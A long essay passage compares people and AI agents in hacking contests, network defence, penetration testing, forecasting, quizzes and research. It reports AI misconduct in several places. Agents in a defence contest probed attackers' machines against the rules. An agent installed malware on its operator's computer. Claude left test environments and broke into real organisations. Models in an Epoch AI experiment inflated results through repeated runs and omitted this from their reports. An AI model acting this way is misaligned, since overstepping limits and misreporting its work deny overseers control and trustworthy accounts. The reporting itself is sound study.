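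Tang and colleagues ran four agents on the same challenges, each with three different Claude models. The best combination solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second. It ran for about four hours and cost $96 in model use. The same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model.

Forty-one of the human participants could use the same models through a chat assistant, but most teams still did worse than the best agent. The most common approach was to paste in a whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. People rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested and typically sent back the output within about 23 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges thought these users were merely passing messages between the model and the computer. Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little.

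People helped much more when they stepped in only occasionally. With hints from its developers, the best agent solved two of the five challenges it had previously failed, raising its score to 5,700, enough for first place. The comparison somewhat favors the agent and its developers, because they knew which challenges to revisit and the human teams had no second chance.

One of the two extra challenges was a program that revealed the flag when someone entered the right password in a window. The agent's computer had no display, so the program would not start, and the agent spent its entire budget trying to fix this. A person told it to read the program's code instead, gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and later suggested looking through more of the code.

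Recognising that the agent was wasting time took judgement, because nothing in the contest showed whether an approach was promising until someone found the flag. Supplying the password list was a form of leverage, because the person had access to something the agent needed.

### Which puzzles are harder for agents

Tang and colleagues found that reverse engineering was harder for agents than for people. Across all 12 combinations, agents had a success rate of about 17% on the three reverse-engineering challenges, about 10 percentage points below the human teams. However, the two best agents each solved two of the three, well above the human average, so the comparison mainly shows that weaker agents struggled.

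Cryptography was easier for agents because they could often read a few files, write a program and run it. On one cryptography challenge, 75% of the agents succeeded, compared with 51% of the human teams. The difference was larger on a logic challenge, which about 92% of the agents and about 44% of the human teams solved. Agents also did better at forensics, where many puzzles need simple steps that a machine can repeat quickly. The two web challenges were difficult for agents whose tools could not keep a session open, although the best agent solved both.

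CAI's results were almost the opposite. In a comparison on 54 challenges, it was 774 times as fast as people at reverse engineering but took about twice as long at cryptography. It was 799 times as fast as people on the easiest difficulty level but slower on the two hardest.

A puzzle's category is therefore a poor guide to whether people or AI agents will do better. Tang and colleagues' examples suggest that it matters more whether an agent can solve the puzzle just by writing and running code, or has to operate a program that keeps changing in response.

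Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told Include Security that models also struggle where they have little to learn from. They cited areas such as puzzles that depend on guessing, some attacks on ciphers, and the internals of software whose documentation is missing or wrong. This fits the explanation that people's lead comes from tacit knowledge, in which case the lead should last longest where examples are scarce.

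Shapira describes another test, AICrypto, that separated knowledge of cryptography from practical skill more directly. The best model answered 97.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 94.1% for the best human expert. In the practical challenges, the best model succeeded about 55% of the time, while the experts averaged 81%. The model could answer questions about the methods but was worse than the experts at choosing one for a particular puzzle and applying it without a mistake.

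### Automated teams in 2026

NeuroGrid took place before the models of 2026 appeared, and results at BSidesSF changed greatly between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and every challenge had at least 25 solutions. Include Security's author reported that the challenges were not much easier than in 2025. The author had come fifth that year playing alone, and estimated that they would have finished about 75th in 2026 without AI.

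In that account, a competitor describes using Claude on a $100-a-month subscription, with little more than an instruction to solve the 2026 challenges. Claude solved almost all of them, but the competitor did not reach the top ten, where teams had automated everything from downloading a new challenge to submitting the flag. Those teams solved most challenges within minutes of release, and speed broke ties. The winners, Veria Labs, ran several models on each challenge at once and used a coordinating program to pass discoveries between them.

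Include Security concluded that players now compete on infrastructure, and that faster systems cost more. Human skill still matters in building those systems, but people do much of that work before the contest begins. These points apply best to easy and medium contests. In harder ones such as DEF CON, agents still could not solve most challenges alone. Those challenges decided who won because dynamic scoring made them worth the most.

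Results from Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, which allowed AI agents, are harder to interpret. According to Pogorelec, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an agent. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. Half of all solutions came within the first 13.8 hours, compared with 26 hours in 2024.

But the registered agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. Strong teams were probably more likely to bring agents, so their high places do not show how much the agents helped. Hack The Box also changed the challenges from year to year. The agents' share counts only accounts that teams had declared, so it may leave out other help people got from AI.

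### Codegate and the DEF CON finals

In July 2026, an agent built by the Korean university KAIST and the organisers of the Codegate hacking competition competed without human help in the competition's 24-hour final. It faced 20 human teams and was 18th after an hour and seventh by the afternoon (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*), but it finished 18th (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won (The Korea Times, 2026, *Mind against machine*).

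The scoring may explain part of the agent's fall in the standings. Many human teams had solved challenges early but held back their answers to check them, so the first standings understated their progress. Once they submitted those answers, dynamic scoring would have reduced the value of any challenge the agent had already solved. Claude had also fallen in the standings at Airbnb's contest after a quick start, although there it had run out of challenges it could solve.

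The human teams at Codegate also used AI, and 유 reports that the way teams combined several models decided the winner. The result shows that one agent working alone did worse than most teams of people using AI, but not how those people would have done without it. Freestyle chess went through a similar period, when a person who managed several engines well could beat an engine playing alone.

The May qualifier for DEF CON's 2026 contest penalised teams for solving challenges with AI alone, while the August finals allowed AI without restriction, according to 이 in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. The qualifier attracted 686 teams, up from 195 the year before (김, 2026, *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선*). In the finals, 12 teams attacked each other's systems and defended their own rather than solving puzzles.

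A rumour spread that the winners, the international team Blue Water, had spent $50,000 on AI models. *해킹 올림픽 '데프콘 2026'이 보여준 것* (김, 2026) quotes a member who said the team had spent less but would not give the amount. Players on smaller teams complained that they had paid for AI themselves and could not compete on equal terms.

Spending did not fully determine the final ranking, however. The runners-up, a Korean team of about 30, reportedly used relatively little AI. A member of Jinddabi's, a team of 100 that finished seventh, said the ranking did not match spending, and that skill with language models now mattered more than hacking knowledge. A Blue Water player disagreed and credited the win mainly to the experience and judgement of the team's veterans.

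These are players' opinions, and a winner has a reason to credit skill over spending. The two views are also compatible. Veterans may now use their judgement mostly to decide which problems to give the models and when to abandon an approach, as the person who helped the agent at William & Mary did. Every finalist could use AI, so the result cannot show how much of a team's success came from its people.

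### Contests that build agents or ban them

In some contests, people compete by building agents. 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026) describes a separate event at DEF CON in which about 200 teams built agents from the models they were given to look for the flags. The team that came fifth adjusted its agents for different kinds of challenge and prioritised challenges by points and difficulty. 안's *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (2026) reports that a Korean government contest that ended in December 2026 also included a task for agents that entrants had designed.

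EPFL, a Swiss university, took the opposite approach and banned AI from the finals of its LakeCTF. The ten teams liked the ban more than the organisers expected, and it made differences in skill and preparation easier to see. Because of the ban, the results don't show whether those players could still beat an agent.

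## 2025 to 2026: attack and defence on live networks

A hacking puzzle stays the same until somebody solves it, and finding the flag confirms the solution. On a live network, defenders can remove an intruder or close the way in during an attack. They also have to keep websites, email and other services running, so they can't protect a machine by switching it off. Mistakes lose a contest team points or a company money, and defenders have no flag to confirm that the last intruder has gone. If people's advantage comes from judgement, it should last longer on live networks than in puzzles.

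### Student teams against teams of agents

In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, each team of eight students runs a vulnerable company network while professional hackers attack it. As Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense* explains, teams must keep services available and complete business tasks, such as setting up a new service or documenting a security policy. They lose points when attackers get in.

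Anthropic entered Claude in the competition's western region in 2025. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifier, where the attackers attacked it less aggressively than they attacked the student teams. It then came 6th of 9 in the two-day regional. Some of its services withstood attacks that did more damage to the student teams, but unlike those teams, it did not have to defend security cameras and other physical equipment.

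Some of Claude's failures had little to do with security. One server in the regional showed an aquarium animation whenever anyone logged on. The text pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory, so the software summarised them and started a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log on. Keane Lucas, who ran the experiment, told Axios that a person can stop the animation with one keyboard command (Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025)). In the qualifier, Claude eventually stopped working on the task and wrote philosophical musings.

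A team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth of nine in the same regional in March 2026. qweary's *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026), an account by one of the attackers, reports that the agents kept fewer services running than most student teams. qweary estimates that they answered more business requests than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of the answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. Anthropic had given each student team $100 of Claude credit, so the agents, working alone, were competing against people who could also use AI.

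The attackers also found that they could influence the agents by writing to them. The agents had printed a letter boasting that they never slept and that they had found a secret account on their machines, which qweary had planted as a decoy. The attackers replied that the agents should look more closely at their own services. Soon afterwards, an attacker took down the team's router, and when it came back, the agents began shutting down healthy services that they believed the attackers had compromised. They took a long time to recover. Like Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, they had acted on a claim from someone who gained from misleading them. The agents also broke the rules by probing the attackers' machines, and the organisers had to intervene.

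### The 2026 national final

Anthropic entered up to 32 agents in the final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, against ten student teams that had each won a regional contest. The agents worked with little human help and finished seventh of 11, according to a *New York Times* report that The Star republished as *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Dakota State University won, and its article *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) credits the team with sustained performance in technical defence, keeping services running and responding to business problems.

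The agents beat four regional champions, which is a strong result, but six student teams still did better over the 16 hours. The margin is hard to judge because each team faced different attackers. The two who attacked the agents, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, relied heavily on Claude themselves.

UT San Antonio's students finished one place above the agents. According to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), the students at one point lost the systems that control who can log on and had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept arriving. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), qweary, who was in the group attacking the sixth-placed team, writes that the students were the first to find and remove malware that the attackers had planted on every team's network. When the attackers activated it, almost every service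 on the scoreboard failed except some of the students'.

The students' defence was uneven too. Their captain said they had strong protection in some places and little in others, and qweary kept control of several machines until the end without the students noticing.

### What people added to the attacking agents

Cowen and Anderson gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes, but not constantly. While Cowen was out buying lunch, one agent noticed that the defenders had installed new software, broke into it with a default password and shared the password with the other agents.

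Another attacker, the security engineer Dan Borges, used agents to work on several dozen machines at once while he planned the next stage. One agent started installing malware on Borges's own computer, reasoning that this was a good way to learn what it did. Borges noticed and called it the worst idea he had ever heard. The agent could carry out the technical steps but missed a danger that was obvious to him.

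Checking an agent's work could also lead to new opportunities. During the final, qweary noticed that an agent was leaving records of its activity despite repeated instructions not to. After stopping the agent, qweary judged that the defenders might have made the same mistake, searched for their records, and found the password to a powerful account, which the attackers used for the rest of the contest.

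Criminal and state-backed attackers also need to check what agents report. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and reviewed its findings between stages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack*. The attackers had to validate everything Claude claimed because it invented results, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. Early users of the stronger 2026 models still had to direct them and validate their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

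### ARTEMIS against professional testers

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In the Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents test a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work.

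The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and another component checks their findings. They ran one version on GPT-5 alone and another on a mixture of models, and counted only the first ten hours of each run. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and seriousness, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness. The table shows the top four entrants, plus the other version of ARTEMIS and the best of the other agents.

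| Entrant | Rank | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The professional who beat it had studied the network from outside before the test officially began, so the win was not quite fair.

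People were much more reliable, though. Only 2 of their 71 findings were false alarms (3%), compared with 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS (32%). In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have seen. The scoring formula did not deduct points for false alarms, although someone has to spend time investigating each one.

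ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness in a remote-control tool that they operated through a browser, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same tool and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to use one weakness to get further into the network. But ARTEMIS could investigate several leads at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also found a weakness in an old server that every professional missed. The professionals gave up because modern browsers would not open the server's page, but ARTEMIS connected with a text-based tool.

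Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so it had the technical skill but had not recognised what to look for. This fits the explanation that people's advantage comes from judgement, although ARTEMIS's trouble with graphical interfaces was probably also a reason it missed the weakness in the remote-control tool.

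The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and outscored half of the professionals, who typically cost about $60 an hour. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional. Both versions used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows how well people and agents find weaknesses on a real network, but not how well they do against defenders who are trying to stop them.

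### Whether defence is harder for AI than attack

A defender has to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 100 machines and each independently has a 99% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them resist is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This makes defence hard for both people and AI systems, so poor results from AI defenders do not by themselves show a human advantage.

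The worst results come from a test of threat hunting, which means searching records of a network's activity for signs of an intruder. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models between 75,000 and 135,000 records at a time and no hints. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in each of 13 categories of attacker behaviour. The best of the first five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average and passed in five categories.

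An updated version covered 11 models, and all of them failed. According to The Indian Express, Claude saw an average of 159 malicious events, reported 113 of them, and had an overall detection rate of 4% to 5%. Reporting every malicious event it saw would have raised that rate by a factor of about 1.4 (159/113), to at most 7%. Most of the failure therefore came from malicious events that Claude never saw, since it could view only ten records at a time and had to decide what to search for.

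The benchmark's developers work for Simbian, which sells AI security tools and, according to SecurityBrief, claims 95% accuracy for its own system. Simbian therefore has a reason to make unaided models look weak. The results also include no scores for human analysts on the same records, so they don't show that people would do better.

A separate test gave AI defenders much more guidance. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) asked models 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company, and supplied findings from earlier questions for 23 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. That score probably overstates its ability, because the data had been public for years and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the records. Still, the large gap between the two tests suggests that AI defenders do far better when someone has already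 decided what to investigate. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) similarly found that models did better with a standard sequence of steps than when they planned an investigation themselves.

A higher spending limit helped DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model, more on attack puzzles than on defensive questions. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, its success rate on the attack puzzles rose from 76% to 86%. Doubling the limit on the defensive questions from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Safeguards complicate comparisons of the strongest models. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the attack puzzles because it refused all 117 attempts.

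*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and defence in 23 matches between two AI teams. Each team had 15 minutes to defend one machine and attack an identical one.

| What counts as success | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: breaking into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: fixing at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defence: also keeping every service running | 23.9% |
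| Defence: also keeping every intruder out | 15.2% |

By the easiest standard, defence succeeded about twice as often as attack. By the stricter standards it succeeded less often, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Defenders could fail the strictest standard even if no attacker broke in. Attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those 33 also had a repaired weakness and full service. Whether AI is better at attack or defence therefore depends heavily on the definition of success.

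AI defenders also did well in larger simulations. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that AI attackers captured 41% to 100% of their targets on networks with no active defender, and 0% to 55% once AI defenders joined. On one military-style network, the attackers captured 16 machines without a defender and none with one. But on a simulated business network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker quickly, then locked itself out and failed to replace stolen passwords. The attacker still captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Alias Robotics, which makes the CAI agent and sells AI security tools, led both this study and the one with 23 matches.

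These simulations pitted AI against AI. The collegiate competitions are stronger evidence of whether people defend better than AI, because students and agents faced the same kind of attack on nearly the same networks. The best students clearly outperformed the agents, but the average student team did not.

### The scale and speed of AI attacks

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. To judge that claim, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, and only one focuses on defence.

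It was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding weaknesses. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of model use to look for them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined.

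A month after the release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments. But access to Mythos was still restricted, and Epoch AI concluded that defenders would have to fix flaws much faster if such models became widely available. The models' rapid improvement adds to that pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

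AI agents have also entered real companies' systems without anyone intending it. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had left its test environment and broken into a real organisation's systems.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that it had deliberately broken into Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success, and its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through another company's software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, but not Anthropic's source code or model weights.

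The two attempts had different targets, so the result isn't a clear win for agents over people. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent the first days on Anthropic's own software and only then turned to a business product that Anthropic uses. Playtech.ro's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk* adds that the published details don't show how much the agents did without human help. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access the same day. By then, the agents had reached the salary records and messages.

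## 2023 to 2026: tacit knowledge and judgement put to the test

People who worked alongside hacking agents helped most when they noticed a false result or saw what to try next. They usually learned within hours whether they were right. Forecasting and open-ended research are a better test of judgement, because the answer can take months to arrive, or experts may disagree about what a good one is.

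### When expert intuition deserves trust

In 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examined when experts should rely on intuition. Klein had studied people whose intuition worked, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. Kahneman, who as a young army psychologist had read Meehl's comparison of experts with formulas, had spent much of his career documenting intuitive errors. They had expected to argue, but they agreed that experts should rely on intuition only if the situation contains reliable cues and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

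Nurses in a unit for newborns met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how, so their knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's sense. Researchers made it explicit by questioning them about particular cases and drawing up a list of signs, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Follow-up work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and produced a course for new nurses.

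Many other experts work in fields where one of the conditions is missing. A stock trader has few reliable cues to learn, because prices already reflect public information. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts forecast long-term political events no better than newspaper readers did. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who had intuitions about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in such cases, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one.

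Skilled people are also inconsistent. In one study, a researcher fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, then compared the formulas with the clinicians on new cases. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, most likely because they applied each clinician's approach consistently.

The same two conditions apply to a trained model. Neither people nor models can become skilled without reliable cues, so people have no advantage there. Where cues are reliable and good records show how each case turned out, a model can practise on far more cases than any person will see. People are most likely to have an advantage where cues exist but the records omit them, or where nobody has scored the results. The nurses had such an advantage before researchers wrote down what they knew. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from bad feedback,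 as the typhoid doctor did. If developers reward reports that look convincing, the model may learn to write convincing reports about work that failed.

### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of expert forecasters it calls Pros. Both teams estimate the chances of real events and may wait months to learn what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

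100 × ln(b / p)

Here b is the probability the bots gave to what happened, and p is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

Suppose the Pros put the chance of a strike at 80% and the bots put it at 60%. If the strike happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8) = −29. If it doesn't, the bots had given 40% to the actual outcome and the Pros 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.4/0.2) = +69. If the true chance is 80%, the bots lose about 9 points on average, even though they sometimes win by a lot.

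Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average scores for six seasons:

| Season | Bots' score per question | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

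In the summer of 2026, ten Pros faced a team of the ten best bots. The gap between the teams was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie depended on selecting the best bots.

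AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did as well on its own set of questions as superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records.

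*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future piece whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that recent tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. But its author has come to think that judgement matters less in forecasting than it seemed to, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long, and an AI system can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's files.

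Developers can also avoid the wait for feedback by testing bots on past events. Hindustan Times explains that they can give a bot only the information available before the event, see what it predicts, then change its instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt. A person who already knows the result can't practise like this. Slow feedback did not preserve the human lead, probably in part because bots could practise on past events.

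Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, are harder to practise on. Only one candidate wins, so nobody sees what would have happened if another had won. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told its author that AI probably still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they had not finished measuring the gap.

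People may also know things that are missing from the available data. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (Reuters, 2026) examined seven fantasy football teams run on the advice of AI chatbots. Fantasy players pick real footballers and score points from their performances. Over the first eight rounds of the 2026–27 English season, the chatbots' teams averaged 499 points, roughly level with the average human player but about 75 points behind the top 1,000. They did worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double. A former champion thought models were weakest at predicting who would play, which depends on injuries and managers' choices. However, if Reuters picked the top 1,000 by their results in those same eight rounds, luck explains part of their lead.

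### Questions written to defeat both sides

Quizzes give instant feedback, but they test one useful kind of judgement, knowing whether you know the answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports two tournaments with 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI agents. The question writers tried to make every question hard for both people and AI. They expected people to struggle with exact facts and links between distant subjects, and AI to struggle with indirect descriptions and cultural references.

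In the main rounds, a moderator read out clues that went from hard to easy, and anyone could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 and barred the whole team from answering again. One question's first clue described a work showing a man with a large head and a multicoloured top hat. An AI agent immediately answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. An experienced player would probably have suspected that the first clue, meant to be the hardest, would not point so plainly to a famous character.

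Each team included both people and agents, and the people could mute an agent that kept interrupting with wrong answers. When people buzzed in, they answered wrongly 20.0% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the agents. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by letting them play throughout. When people and agents disagreed in the bonus rounds, the agents' stated confidence was almost no help in telling who was right.

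When one of a team's two agents agreed with the humans' wrong answer, the team did not accept a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that strong teams were especially likely to do this because they trusted their first answer too much.

The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were far behind the best models by the end of 2026. The results show that humans were better at judging when to answer, but this may not be true of newer models.

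### Research with a budget and a deadline

In early comparisons of people and AI at machine-learning research, the winner depended on the time allowed. Margondai and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems on which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents. Both sides could check their scores as they worked, so slow feedback doesn't explain the reversal. People may have been better at abandoning an approach that had stopped working.

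Agents have since improved at longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), their estimated success rate on the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to develop a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, which trains a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of that method's gain. Its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared equal training times and counted only the parts of the method that fitted the task. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

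Both models' reports made the results look better than they were, because the models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. If a change to the training has no effect, but chance typically moves the final score by about 1 point either way, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. That looks like progress to anyone who doesn't know about the other nine. Records of the models' reasoning show that both knew the repeats would inflate their scores, but Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only briefly and Sol's left them out.

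However, the human method was a published success, and most researchers with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good, so the experiment doesn't show that the models did worse than a typical researcher. Someone did have to check the models' work. Newer models that already knew about the human method still fell short of it, so finding the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

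*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested judgement more directly. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with little human help. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

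The authors rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small datasets and dropped them after weak results. Both then settled for negative findings that their experiments were too limited to support, and left more than half their model budget unspent. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's experiment, they did not hide or misrepresent their results. But when AI reviewers criticised the design of their research, the agents mostly added caveats to their papers and kept the design.

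The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had days to answer, and no human researchers attempted the same task under the same limits. Still, the agents left time and money unused, which is hard to attribute to the grading.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger comparison with a similar result. The 936 studies by AI agents scored higher than recent human papers on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. A genuinely new method, concept or problem appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies. People had chosen the agents' broad themes, so the agents had help with part of the judgement.

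### The case for military intuition

Supporters of keeping people in charge of lethal decisions often appeal to human intuition. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, describe three versions of this argument in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*. The first is that people have spiritual access to moral truth. The second is that evolution gave people a sense of danger that no machine can acquire. The third is that experienced commanders, like firefighters, can match a confusing situation to something they have seen before and act quickly.

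Hill and Gerras think military planners should not assume any of these. No test of decisions could refute the spiritual version. The evolutionary version confuses how people reach a decision with how good it is, and a machine can choose well without thinking like a person. Experience is the most plausible source of an advantage, but war rarely provides the conditions that expert intuition needs. Each war differs from the last, commanders get little repeated practice, and they may never learn whether another decision would have worked. An AI system can also survive and learn from its mistakes, whereas some commanders are killed by theirs.

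This argument gives good reason to distrust commanders' intuition, but less reason to trust AI. A model trained on past wars or simulations would have the same trouble with unreliable cues and missing feedback, and it would learn little from surviving a mistake that nobody recognized. Hill and Gerras respond that newer systems need much less data. They also accept that expert intuition may be a real advantage, and want the armed forces to test it against AI before basing policy on it.

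### What would count against either side

One reply to all these cases is that "judgement" is just a name for whatever developers have not yet measured and trained. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* comes close to this view. It draws on computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The essay suggests, while admitting some exaggeration, that whatever AI can't do is something the lesson hasn't yet been applied to.

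Forecasting supports this reply, since the Pros' lead fell from 20 points a question to almost nothing in about a year. Skill at research is changing too. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for faster ways to train a small language model and found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the other models tested. The differences included which experiments the models chose and how they interpreted noisy results, both of which take judgement. But none of the models found a fundamentally new method.

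But people can say "not yet" to excuse any failure, however long it lasts. Those who defend human judgement can make the same mistake by dropping each skill from their definition of it once machines master that skill. Even the researchers who studied the Opus 4.8 agents disagreed about whether the agents' failures came from poor judgement, a lack of creativity or sticking too firmly to early conclusions.

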